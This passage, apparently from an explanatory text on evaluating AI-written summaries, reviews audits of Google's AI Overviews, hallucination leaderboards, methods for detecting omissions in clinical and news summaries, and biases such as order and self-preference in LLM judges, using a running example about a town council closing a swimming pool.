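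Two graduate students, one of them the first author, checked both steps by hand. To test the splitting, they read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims that the model had taken from them. Only 24 of the claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six, which the judge therefore could not check. It had missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 overviews.

The students tested the judge by relabelling 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with it on 98. They agreed with all 60 of the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted labels, so a flag from this judge is good evidence of a problem. The test is much weaker on problems the judge missed, because it included only 20 of the 82,933 claims labelled clear. The students found one of those 20 labels too generous, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%. If 5% of the clear claims were unsupported,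 the overall rate would be about 15%. The students also worked from the pages that the judge had matched to each claim, so they could have missed evidence on a page it had overlooked.

Other problems inflate the rate. The researchers' program did not read social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would usually look unsupported. If those sites supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%, which Xu and colleagues treat as a floor. Weather searches also inflate the rate, because the overview takes temperatures from a live feed and the cited page shows new figures by the time the program reads it. Only 48% of the claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% for health.

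### Hard questions and quoted fragments

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran the second audit at the request of The New York Times. It tested the overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited sources supported each statement (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*).

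Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. Across all the overviews, the sources supported 67% of 4,876 claims. An overview counts as correct here if it answers the question correctly, even if it gives the right date and adds a doubtful detail.

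A person at Oumi checked the judge's work on 25 overviews that had given correct answers, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At three claims per overview, that is roughly 75 claims, and finding no false positives among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. This suggests that the judge is not wildly wrong. But the check included no overviews with wrong answers, and outsiders can't repeat it because Oumi has not released HallOumi++. Oumi also has a commercial interest in showing that its detector finds problems.

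Google objected to the choice of questions. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google," according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the New York Times article. The company also pointed out that some of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, and it prefers a smaller set that its own researchers have corrected. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. That reasonably answers the complaint about errors, but not the complaint that few people search for such obscure facts. Errors in the answer key can't affect the 67% anyway, because the judge compared claims with the cited sources.

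That complaint matters for the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and 9% of that is about 50 million an hour. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. If overviews appeared only as often as they did for trending searches, the figure would be about seven million an hour, even with SimpleQA's error rate.

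Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, with those from early 2026, on 158 questions that had usable overviews both times. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The newer model apparently gave better answers with worse citations. The article describes 37% and then 56% of *correct* answers as ungrounded, but in Webb's account these are shares of all 158 overviews. Among correct answers, the shares were about 42% and 60%.

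### Why 11% and 33% can both be right

The questions are an obvious difference. Many pages cover a trending basketball game, while few give the year of an obscure award.

The audits also gave their judges different evidence. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi used only overviews whose links all did so. Its judge saw only those passages. Suppose an overview about Harwick reports the 7 to 4 vote and links to the sentence about roof repairs. The article reports the vote but the linked sentence doesn't, so Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported and Oumi would not. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the passages. Oumi's 33% is therefore a better measure of how well the linked passages support an overview than of how often Gemini makes things up.

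The claims themselves were probably different sizes. Xu and colleagues broke their overviews into an average of 12.9 claims. Oumi's had about three each, and Webb writes of checking each sentence, which may contain several facts. If 11% of single facts are unsupported and the errors are independent, the share of three-fact sentences with at least one unsupported fact is

1 − 0.89³ = 0.295

So the size of a claim could in principle explain most of the gap, although answers to simple factual questions may also just be shorter.

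The judges may also have used different standards for what counts as support. HallOumi++ has labels such as "inferred" and "common knowledge", and Webb doesn't explain which of them counted as support. Neither audit varied these factors one at a time, so the two reports can't show how much each contributes.

### From claims to whole texts

The audits come much closer on the share of overviews with no unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues found 41.9%, and Oumi found at least 39%. Oumi's figure is a minimum because it reports full support only for the correct overviews. Claims were unsupported three times as often in Oumi's audit, but each overview had about a quarter as many claims.

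If a share *s* of claims is supported, and each claim is supported or not independently of the others, a text with *n* claims is fully supported with probability *s*ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as *n* grows.

| Claims supported | Texts of 3 claims | Texts of 13 claims | Texts of 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 88% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 51% | 21% |
| 89% | 70% | 22% | 3% |
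| 67% | 30% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

The formula gives 22% for the trending searches and 30% for Oumi's questions, both well below what the audits found.

This is partly because overviews vary in length. If half of them had 4 claims and half had 22, the average would still be 13, but the formula would give 63% for the short ones and 8% for the long ones, or 35% overall.

Errors also cluster within summaries. A model that misreads a page may get several facts wrong at once, and nearly every number in a weather overview may fail the check. In the audit of trending searches, the 4,350 overviews with any unsupported claim had an average of 2.5 each. More than half of the claims were unsupported in 205 of the 7,491 overviews that Xu and colleagues could check. If errors were independent and every overview had 13 claims, we would expect only one or two such overviews.

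Without assuming that errors are independent, one can infer very little about whole texts from a claim-level rate. At 13 claims per overview and 11% unsupported, there is an average of 1.43 unsupported claims per overview. Every overview could contain at least one, or the errors could all fall in 11% of the overviews and leave the other 89% fully supported. Anyone who needs the share of fully supported overviews therefore has to count them directly.

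Text-level figures also magnify the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently each time, will find fault with 23% of fully supported 13-claim texts. Facts lost when texts are split into claims make more texts appear fully supported. The true share of fully supported overviews is probably below 41.9%, because most of the overviews the students read contained facts that nobody had checked.

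### Vectara's leaderboard

Public rankings of models usually report the text-level figure. One of the best known comes from Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering systems. Vectara has each model summarise the same articles, then scores every summary with its own detector, HHEM, a small model trained to recognise unsupported content. It counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports the share of each model's summaries that score below 0.5 as that model's hallucination rate.

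The original dataset for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than 217 words, and it became too easy. In August 2025, the top ten models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3%, a difference of about seven summaries. Vectara replaced the dataset in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, including a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

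Rates rose sharply on the new dataset. The table combines launch results with May 2026 figures that CodingFleet took from the leaderboard. All of these results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Summaries flagged | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | Launch |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5% | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | May 2026 |
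| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | Launch |

Surprisingly, a small, cheap model did better than its maker's flagship. At launch, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 also had rates above 10%. These models may really add more to a text. The prompt forbids inference as well as outside knowledge, and a model that reasons at length may be more likely to draw conclusions the article doesn't state. In the Harwick case, such a conclusion could be as harmless as "passed by three votes". Longer summaries also contain more claims that can fail the check. The prompt caps their length at 20% of the article's, and Vectara publishes each model's average length but doesn't adjust the rates for it.

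HHEM may also make more mistakes on some models' writing than on others'. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Vectara, tested the free version of the detector on four human-labelled datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The detector's balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8%. The commercial version that scores the new leaderboard may be better, but the result is a reason not to read much into a gap of one or two points.

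The leaderboard measures only faithfulness, so a model could do well by copying sentences from the articles or by refusing to summarise hard ones, since refusals don't count towards the rate. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles that each model summarises, and its launch ranking left out models below 95%.

### Learning from marked summaries of the same article

Tamber and colleagues also built a more accurate judge, FaithJudge, by giving it human-annotated examples. The examples come from FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages in every summary and classed them as unwanted, benign (true but not in the article) or questionable. To grade one of these summaries, FaithJudge receives the article and the other nine summaries with their annotations.

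The marks show where models tend to go wrong on this article. If annotators have marked "until 2030" in one Harwick summary and pointed to the sentence that gives 2028, a judge can use that mark to check the date in another summary. The marks also show how strict the annotators were.

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with at most 68.8% for the same model without the marked summaries. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries annotators had labelled unwanted and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It was much less predictable on the benign cases, which people also find difficult, and flagged 34 of the 84.

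FaithJudge's more accurate verdicts produced a ranking closer to the annotators'. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the annotators, compared with 16 for the original leaderboard. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the leaderboard because FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed.

People have to mark several summaries of every article before the method can be used. It therefore suits a leaderboard, which gives each new model the same articles, but not checking a summary of this morning's meeting. Tamber and colleagues used it to rank 30 models, after adding questions and business data from RAGTruth that annotators had also marked.

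### FACTS Grounding and the empty answer

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request written by a person, such as a question or an instruction to summarise. The model must answer from the document alone. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples and three judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same examples but uses a revised prompt and two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

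Each judge decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support in the response. A response fails if even one of these claims is unsupported. A model's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the two judges.

This rule alone would reward saying very little. For example, a user might ask for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a long report, and the model might reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. The judges therefore also decide whether a response meaningfully addresses the request, and fail it if it doesn't. "The council made a decision about a local facility" would presumably fail as a summary of the Harwick article. But this is a yes-or-no test for evasive answers, so a response that covers only half of the important points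 could still pass.

Cheng and colleagues tested the grounding judges on 320 responses that people had rated. The counts below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported responses flagged | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Supported responses wrongly flagged | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.70 |

These were the best combinations of judge and prompt that the team tried, on a measure that weights supported and unsupported responses equally, but they are still weak judges. On average, they wrongly flagged 22% of the supported responses, so a model that never made an unsupported claim might score only about 78%.

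The scores from December 2025 look different in that light.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

Many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures are probably false alarms, so we can't conclude that a quarter of its responses contain something made up. There is also no simple way to correct the scores. At the error rates in the test, the two judges would flag only 58% of responses even if every one were unsupported, which would give a score of 42. But o3 scored lower than that, so either the judges treat its responses differently from those in the test, or the filter rejected many of them.

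The four highest scores belong to the two judges and two other Gemini models. Using judges from two companies should limit any favouritism, and the low scores for o3 and GPT-5.1 show that OpenAI's models don't automatically do well. Still, a ranking from a judge whose maker has no model near the top would be reassuring. Google DeepMind (2025) has at least handed the testing and the private part of the dataset to Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions.

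The two leaderboards rank some models differently. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth on FACTS Grounding, where it failed 31% of the time, but missed the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard, where it failed 13.6% of the time. A "hallucination rate" depends on the documents, the request and the judge as well as the model, so a figure quoted without those details means little.

### Unverifiable and false

A claim that fails a source check may still be true. To measure how much this matters, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about the subjects each article linked to, which tended to become more obscure with every step. The articles had no source, so this tested factuality. For a sample of the articles, a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared up to ten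 claims per article with the Wikipedia page on the same subject and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the page.

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Articles checked | Confirmed | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
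| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% is based on only ten articles, but the share of claims confirmed as true still fell by 29 points between the second row and the last. The share found false hardly changed, so almost all of the decline was matched by a rise in claims that Wikipedia could neither confirm nor refute. The table covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia page, which leaves out about half of those sampled at six links.

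The data don't show whether the model asserts more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Wikipedia can contradict an invented birthplace only if it gives the real one, and a short page on a minor figure often won't. False claims about obscure subjects would therefore tend to be counted as unverifiable, in the last column. At six links, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere between 56% and 99%. Saeed and Razniewski nevertheless conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about such subjects, and that the available evidence just doesn't cover the model's knowledge. They are more careful in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper from September, where they describe the unverifiable claims as either obscure knowledge or plausible invention.

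Some claims that a judge can't confirm from Wikipedia are true. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the judge confirmed four of ten claims from Wikipedia and left six open. When it searched a list of 133 trusted websites instead, it found support for five of those six. Broader evidence doesn't always help this much. Of 433 subjects with no Wikipedia page, the trusted sites had usable material on 311, and the judge could confirm only 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects.

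A human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 each of supported, refuted and unverifiable. The annotator mostly agreed with the supported and unverifiable verdicts, but classed only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted. So even among the small share of claims that the judge found false, there are some that Wikipedia doesn't contradict, including at least 9 of the 33 reviewed.

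Oumi's audit of AI Overviews found that the linked passages didn't support a third of the claims. Webb describes those claims as hallucinated, but the audit didn't establish that. Xu and colleagues distinguished claims that the cited pages contradicted (2.7%) from claims that the pages didn't address (7.0%).

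## Finding what a summary leaves out

A summary can pass every claim check and still mislead. Here is another summary of the Harwick article:

> **D:** Harwick town council will run free buses to the swimming pool in Denby, nine miles away, until 2028.

The article supports all of this, so a claim checker would give the summary a perfect score. But anyone who reads only this sentence will think the council has given swimmers a new service, when it has voted to close their pool. The checker misses the closure because it checks only the claims in the summary, and none of them mentions it.

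### A car accident without the collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found a more extreme case in summaries of a video. In a 25-second animated clip, a car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers gave this clip and a nearly identical one to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They asked each model five times per clip for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the event's central details.

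Lack of space can't explain the missing collision, since 300 words is plenty for 25 seconds of video. The models may not have recognised the collision, in which case the error was in interpreting the video rather than in choosing what to include. The summaries also contained many false statements, such as mentions of extra pedestrians and erratic driving, but deleting them would not have added the collision.

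Two similar clips and one prompt are too few to establish a typical rate. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) reports a larger test with 120 clips. In that test, 64.2% of the summaries captured every legally relevant event visible in the video, and 55% had no factual errors.

In a separate experiment, Sim and colleagues tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember. Participants watched one of the two clips, which differ only in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later they read a summary and answered 12 questions with two options each. Some got a summary the researchers had edited to describe the wrong sign. Among the 328 participants in the analysis, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian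 outlet Medical Insider, reports that the effect persisted whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the summary.

This experiment tested a false detail, so it doesn't show that people would forget a collision because a summary left it out. Part of the gap may also come from accurate summaries reminding people of the right sign. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a meeting's attendees to catch mistakes in its summary.

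### Omissions and inventions in an emergency department

Medicine has some of the best data on how often models leave things out. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had two models summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency-medicine residents compared each summary with the note. They counted an omission when the summary lacked something they thought it should include, an invention when it added something the note didn't contain, and an inaccuracy when it misreported something in the note.

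| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries with an invention | 64% | 42% |
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Median length | 370 words | 235 words |

GPT-4's summaries contained much less invented information than GPT-3.5's but left out relevant information almost as often. They were also about a third shorter, so GPT-4 may have been better at choosing what to include but had less room for it.

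The measured invention rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Of the 48 inventions in GPT-4's summaries that the researchers categorised, 15 were guesses at words that anonymisation had removed from the notes. A hospital's own system would use notes without those gaps.

Most of GPT-4's errors were minor. On a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), a senior emergency doctor gave omissions an average of 0.67 and inventions 0.42. Two omissions scored 4 (potential for permanent harm). One summary omitted that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The worst error, an invention, scored 6. GPT-4 filled a gap in one note with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", but the patient had a migraine.

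Both models date from June 2023, so these rates don't describe current systems. But *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation in which omissions still outnumbered hallucinations, with clinicians finding 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts. That evaluation counted individual errors in different records, so it can't show how much models have improved since 2023. Both results suggest, though, that a hospital that checks only for hallucinations will miss many errors clinicians care about.

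### Counting key facts

The usual way to measure coverage is to list the source's key facts, mark which of them the summary contains, and divide:

coverage = key facts in the summary / all key facts on the list

Most of the difficulty is in drawing up the list. Suppose that a reporter who follows the council and a regular swimmer each pick five key facts from the Harwick article. They use their lists to score summary D and two of the summaries from the start:

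- **A:** The council voted to close the Mill Street pool because it cannot afford roof repairs.
- **C:** Harwick swimmers will get free buses to Denby after their local pool shuts in September.

| Key fact | Whose list | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street pool is closing. | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| The vote was 7 to 4. | Reporter | No | No | No |
| The council cannot afford the roof repairs. | Reporter | Yes | No | No |
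| The repairs would cost £2.1 million. | Reporter | No | No | No |
| About 300 residents protested. | Reporter | No | No | No |
| The pool closes in September. | Swimmer | No | Yes | No |
| Free buses will run to the pool in Denby. | Swimmer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denby is nine miles away. | Swimmer | No | No | Yes |
| The buses will run until 2028. | Swimmer | No | No | Yes |
| **Coverage on the reporter's list** | | **2/5** | **1/5** | **0/5** |
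| **Coverage on the swimmer's list** | | **1/5** | **3/5** | **3/5** |

Summary A covers twice as much of the reporter's list as summary C does, but only a third as much of the swimmer's. The reporter and the swimmer agree about what each summary contains, and neither has made a mistake.

The swimmer's list also gives D the same score as C, although D never mentions that the pool is closing. The formula counts every key fact equally, so including two details about the buses makes up for omitting the closure and its date. Giving the closure more weight would fix this, but then someone has to choose the weights as well as the facts.

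Like claim scores, coverage also depends on how finely the facts are divided. If the reporter had combined the two facts about repairs, A's coverage would be 2/4 or 1/4, depending on whether a half-covered fact counts as covered.

### FineSurE

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, used a language model to do the marking. Their method gives the model a numbered summary and a list of key facts, each a short sentence with a single piece of information. For every key fact, the model decides whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, which sentences it comes from. A program then calculates two scores:

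completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = summary sentences that contain a key fact / all summary sentences

Completeness, another name for coverage, is the share of key facts that a summary contains. In one example, a three-sentence summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria contains three of the four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that match a key fact. Here it is 67%, because the last sentence, about a prince who promised pilots free Bentleys, matches none. Conciseness also depends on the list of key facts, since a sentence about the buses to Denby would count as padding on the reporter's list but not on the swimmer's.

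By default, people write the list of key facts. If nobody has, GPT-4 can extract one from a reference summary, so the list depends on what that summary's writer chose to include. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of list on a dataset of 2,500 news summaries from 25 systems, in which people had marked the key facts each summary contained. The table shows how closely several methods matched the human completeness scores. G-Eval, the method described earlier that weights a judge's scores by their probabilities, also used GPT-4.

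| Method | Correlation on single summaries | Rank correlation across systems |
|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, human list | 0.688 | 0.949 |
| FineSurE, GPT-4's list | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| G-Eval | 0.314 | 0.908 |

When FineSurE used the human list, it had the same key facts as the annotators, so it only had to find them in the summary. The lower correlation it achieved using GPT-4's list better indicates how it would perform without a human list. The comparison also puts G-Eval at a disadvantage, because Song and colleagues used its coherence score in place of a completeness score, and a summary can be coherent without including the main event. FineSurE still did better when they adapted G-Eval's prompts to ask about completeness. But the original G-Eval was as good at ranking summarization systems as FineSurE with GPT-4's list.

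Song and colleagues then scored eight models' summaries of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries were the most faithful and GPT-4o's were the most concise. GPT-4 Turbo's were the most complete, but they included only 63.9% of the key facts.

Later methods depend less on a human-made list or a reference summary. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) introduced three automatic measures that compare a text with a set of source documents. They can catch an answer that presents only one side of a disagreement. They assume that the documents contain all the key information about the question, but the documents may also contain plenty that is irrelevant, so the key information still has to be separated from the rest.

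### Why a few passages are not enough

Earlier experiments showed that a judge can often check a claim using only the source sentences most similar to it. This doesn't work for omissions, because there is no claim to search with. Searching for the passages most similar to the whole summary leads the judge away from omissions, because the summary already covers those passages. For summary D, such a search would return the sentence about buses and might skip the one about the closure.

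Someone has to read the whole source to decide what belongs in the summary. With a list of key facts, a judge needs only the list and the summary to mark which facts are missing. Making a new list for every source takes the most work, particularly when the source is a hospital record with hundreds of sentences.

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to find omissions in summaries. It learns from summaries that clinicians had already written. They collected the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, with about 580 sentences per stay. GPT-5 mini compared each sentence with the clinician's summary of that stay and labelled it as directly included (5.9%), indirectly reflected (30.5%) or absent (63.5%). They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would include, taking the rest of the record into account.

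To check a new AI-written summary, the small model reads the whole record, however long, and picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include. A language-model judge looks for those sentences in the summary, and OmitEHR reports the missing ones as possible omissions. Each check cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the judge, roughly a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

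Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flagged omissions for each summary, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from a method in which GPT-5 mini scored the importance of each sentence. Even by this lenient standard, more than four in ten of OmitEHR's flags were false alarms. Each flag came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the reviewers.

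The training labels are another weakness. When two clinicians labelled a sample of 300 sentences, they agreed with each other more (a weighted kappa of 0.65) than either agreed with GPT-5 mini (0.45 and 0.41). OmitEHR also learns from what clinicians included, so if they routinely left out something important, it will learn to ignore that too.

### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to detect omissions without asking a judge whether the summary contains a fact. If we change the vote in the Harwick article from 7–4 to 8–3, a language model should assign a lower probability to a summary that reports a 7–4 vote, but about the same probability as before to a summary that leaves out the count.

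The method measures how much changing a fact in the source lowers the probabilities a model assigns to the summary's tokens. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities given the original source, then subtracts the same average given the altered source. A large drop suggests that the summary covers the fact, and little or no drop suggests an omission. Averaging over up to three different changes makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

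Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, each with one summary that included a particular fact and one that omitted it. They measured how often the method rated a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. With four open models, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the eight alternatives, an entailment model that looked for the fact in the summary, scored 0.640. None of the alternatives used one of today's strongest models as a judge, so the method's advantage might be smaller in practice.

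The scores depended on altering the right fact, falling to between 0.533 and 0.553 with changes meant for other facts. They also depended on wording, dropping to between 0.591 and 0.624 when Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning. Much of the signal may therefore come from words that the summary shares with the source, so the method could fail to recognize a fact that the summary states in different words.

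Someone also has to choose which fact to test. The method can show whether a summary depends on the vote count, but not whether the vote count matters.

### Important for which decision

One way to choose key facts is to ask what the reader will do with the summary. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) treats a fact as critical if losing it would change the reader's decision. For a swimmer deciding whether to renew an annual membership, the September closure is critical and the vote count isn't. A campaigner who wants to reverse the council's decision may care much more about the vote count, because it shows that only two councillors would need to change sides. This definition is more specific than "importance", but a developer still has to know who the readers are and what they are deciding.

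Checking for omissions also separates what readers need from what they like. *Remembered as Brief* finds that when chatbots store users' preferences, those preferences can make the model drop critical information. In one test, the stored profile described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user asked the model to keep things simple. Telling the model never to leave out information that could change the user's decision mostly made it add a warning that its answer was incomplete. Having the model first list what the user had to know, without seeing the profile, restored more of the missing information.

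## Judging essays, stories and reports

Suppose a school in Harwick sets the essay question "Should the council close the Mill Street pool?" One pupil argues that the town can't afford the repairs. Another argues that many children won't learn to swim if the nearest pool is nine miles away. Both get their facts right and write well. A judge can check the cost of the repairs against the newspaper article, but that won't determine which essay is better.

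Developers want to know which of two systems writes better essays. A score from 1 to 5 is hard to interpret because nobody has defined what a 4 means for an essay. It is easier to ask which of two essays is better.

### Comparing two texts at a time

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and two essays and replies with the number of the better one. The program then swaps the order of the essays and asks again. If the same essay wins both times, it gets a point. If each essay wins once, each gets half a point.

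To compare two systems, X and Y, a developer has both of them write essays on 100 questions and adds up the points. Suppose X gets 58 and Y gets 42. With more than two systems, the developer also needs a way to combine the tallies into a ranking. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength *s* and chooses the strengths that best fit this formula:

probability that X beats Y = *s*(X) / (*s*(X) + *s*(Y))

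Suppose Y also beats a third system, Z, by 60 to 40. If Z has a strength of 1, these results give Y a strength of 1.5 and X a strength of about 2.07. The model predicts that X would beat Z 67% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. A leaderboard can therefore rank many systems without comparing every pair.

Scoring essays one at a time is much cheaper than comparing them in pairs, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing 20 systems with each other on 100 questions in both orders takes 38,000 calls to the judge, whereas scoring every essay once takes 2,000. But a comparison makes the judge choose between two essays that it would often give the same score if it rated them separately. The resulting ranking shows only relative quality, so the top system could still write essays that no teacher would pass.

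### When the order decides

A model reads the second essay with the first already in its context, and it may also lean towards a label such as "1" or "A" whatever text carries it. Neither matters much when one essay is plainly better. When the two are close, the order can decide the result. The following invented results for X and Y produce the 58 to 42 tally above:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
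|---|---|
| X wins both times | 42 |
| Y wins both times | 26 |
| Whichever essay comes first wins | 28 |
| Whichever essay comes second wins | 4 |

If the developer had always put X first, X would have won 70 of the 100 comparisons. With Y always first, X would have won 46 and lost the contest. Swapping the order exposes the problem, because it changed 32 verdicts even though the essays stayed the same.

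Giving half a point to each side cancels the effect of order on average, but it doesn't show which essay is better in any of those 32 pairs. Choosing the order at random also cancels the effect over many comparisons, but it can't correct a single one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, estimates an "order term" for each judge, which measures any leftover preference for version A or version B. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, avoids the effect by scoring each response in its own prompt instead of comparing responses.

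### Length and polish

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that judges' preference for long answers has been known since 2023. This preference is harder to isolate than a preference for the answer shown first, because an essay with four good arguments is usually longer than one with two and may deserve to win. A developer can separate length from quality by adding a paragraph to an essay that only repeats an earlier paragraph in new words. If the padded essay wins comparisons it lost before, the judge is rewarding length.

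*DSArena* (2026) makes a related comparison, using working time instead of word count. It asks people to choose between reports by AI agents that analyse data, and compares their votes on 500 pairs with those of three recent judges. People chose the faster agent 37.4% of the time and the judges 31.1% on average, so both leaned towards the slower agent. A slower analysis may well be deeper, so this isn't evidence that padding wins votes.

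In this test, human voters gave more weight to polished presentation, including visual clarity, than the language-model judges did. The judges gave more weight to statistical justification.

A judge's preference for a style of writing can be hard to detect because human raters may share it. One of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used contains answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time. Three language-model judges that read the answers matched the ratings between 65.0% and 71.6% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule. The judges may have weighed each answer carefully, but a judge that only preferred ChatGPT's prose would have matched the ratings about as often.

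Sometimes a judge's preference comes from the developer's instructions. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, warns that prompts rewarding clarity, brevity and structure will favour models such as OpenAI's o3. Adding "clear and well organised" to a rubric for advertising slogans could therefore change which model wins without the developer noticing.

### A judge's own writing

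Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a study from the era of GPT-4 and Claude 2, measured this with summaries. The judge scored each summary from 1 to 5, weighting the possible scores by their probabilities as in G-Eval. If GPT-4 gave its own summary of an article a 3.0 and Claude 2's a 2.0, Claude's normalised score was 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. A score of 0.5 means the judge rated both equally. GPT-4 was also significantly better at recognising its own summaries than the study's two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

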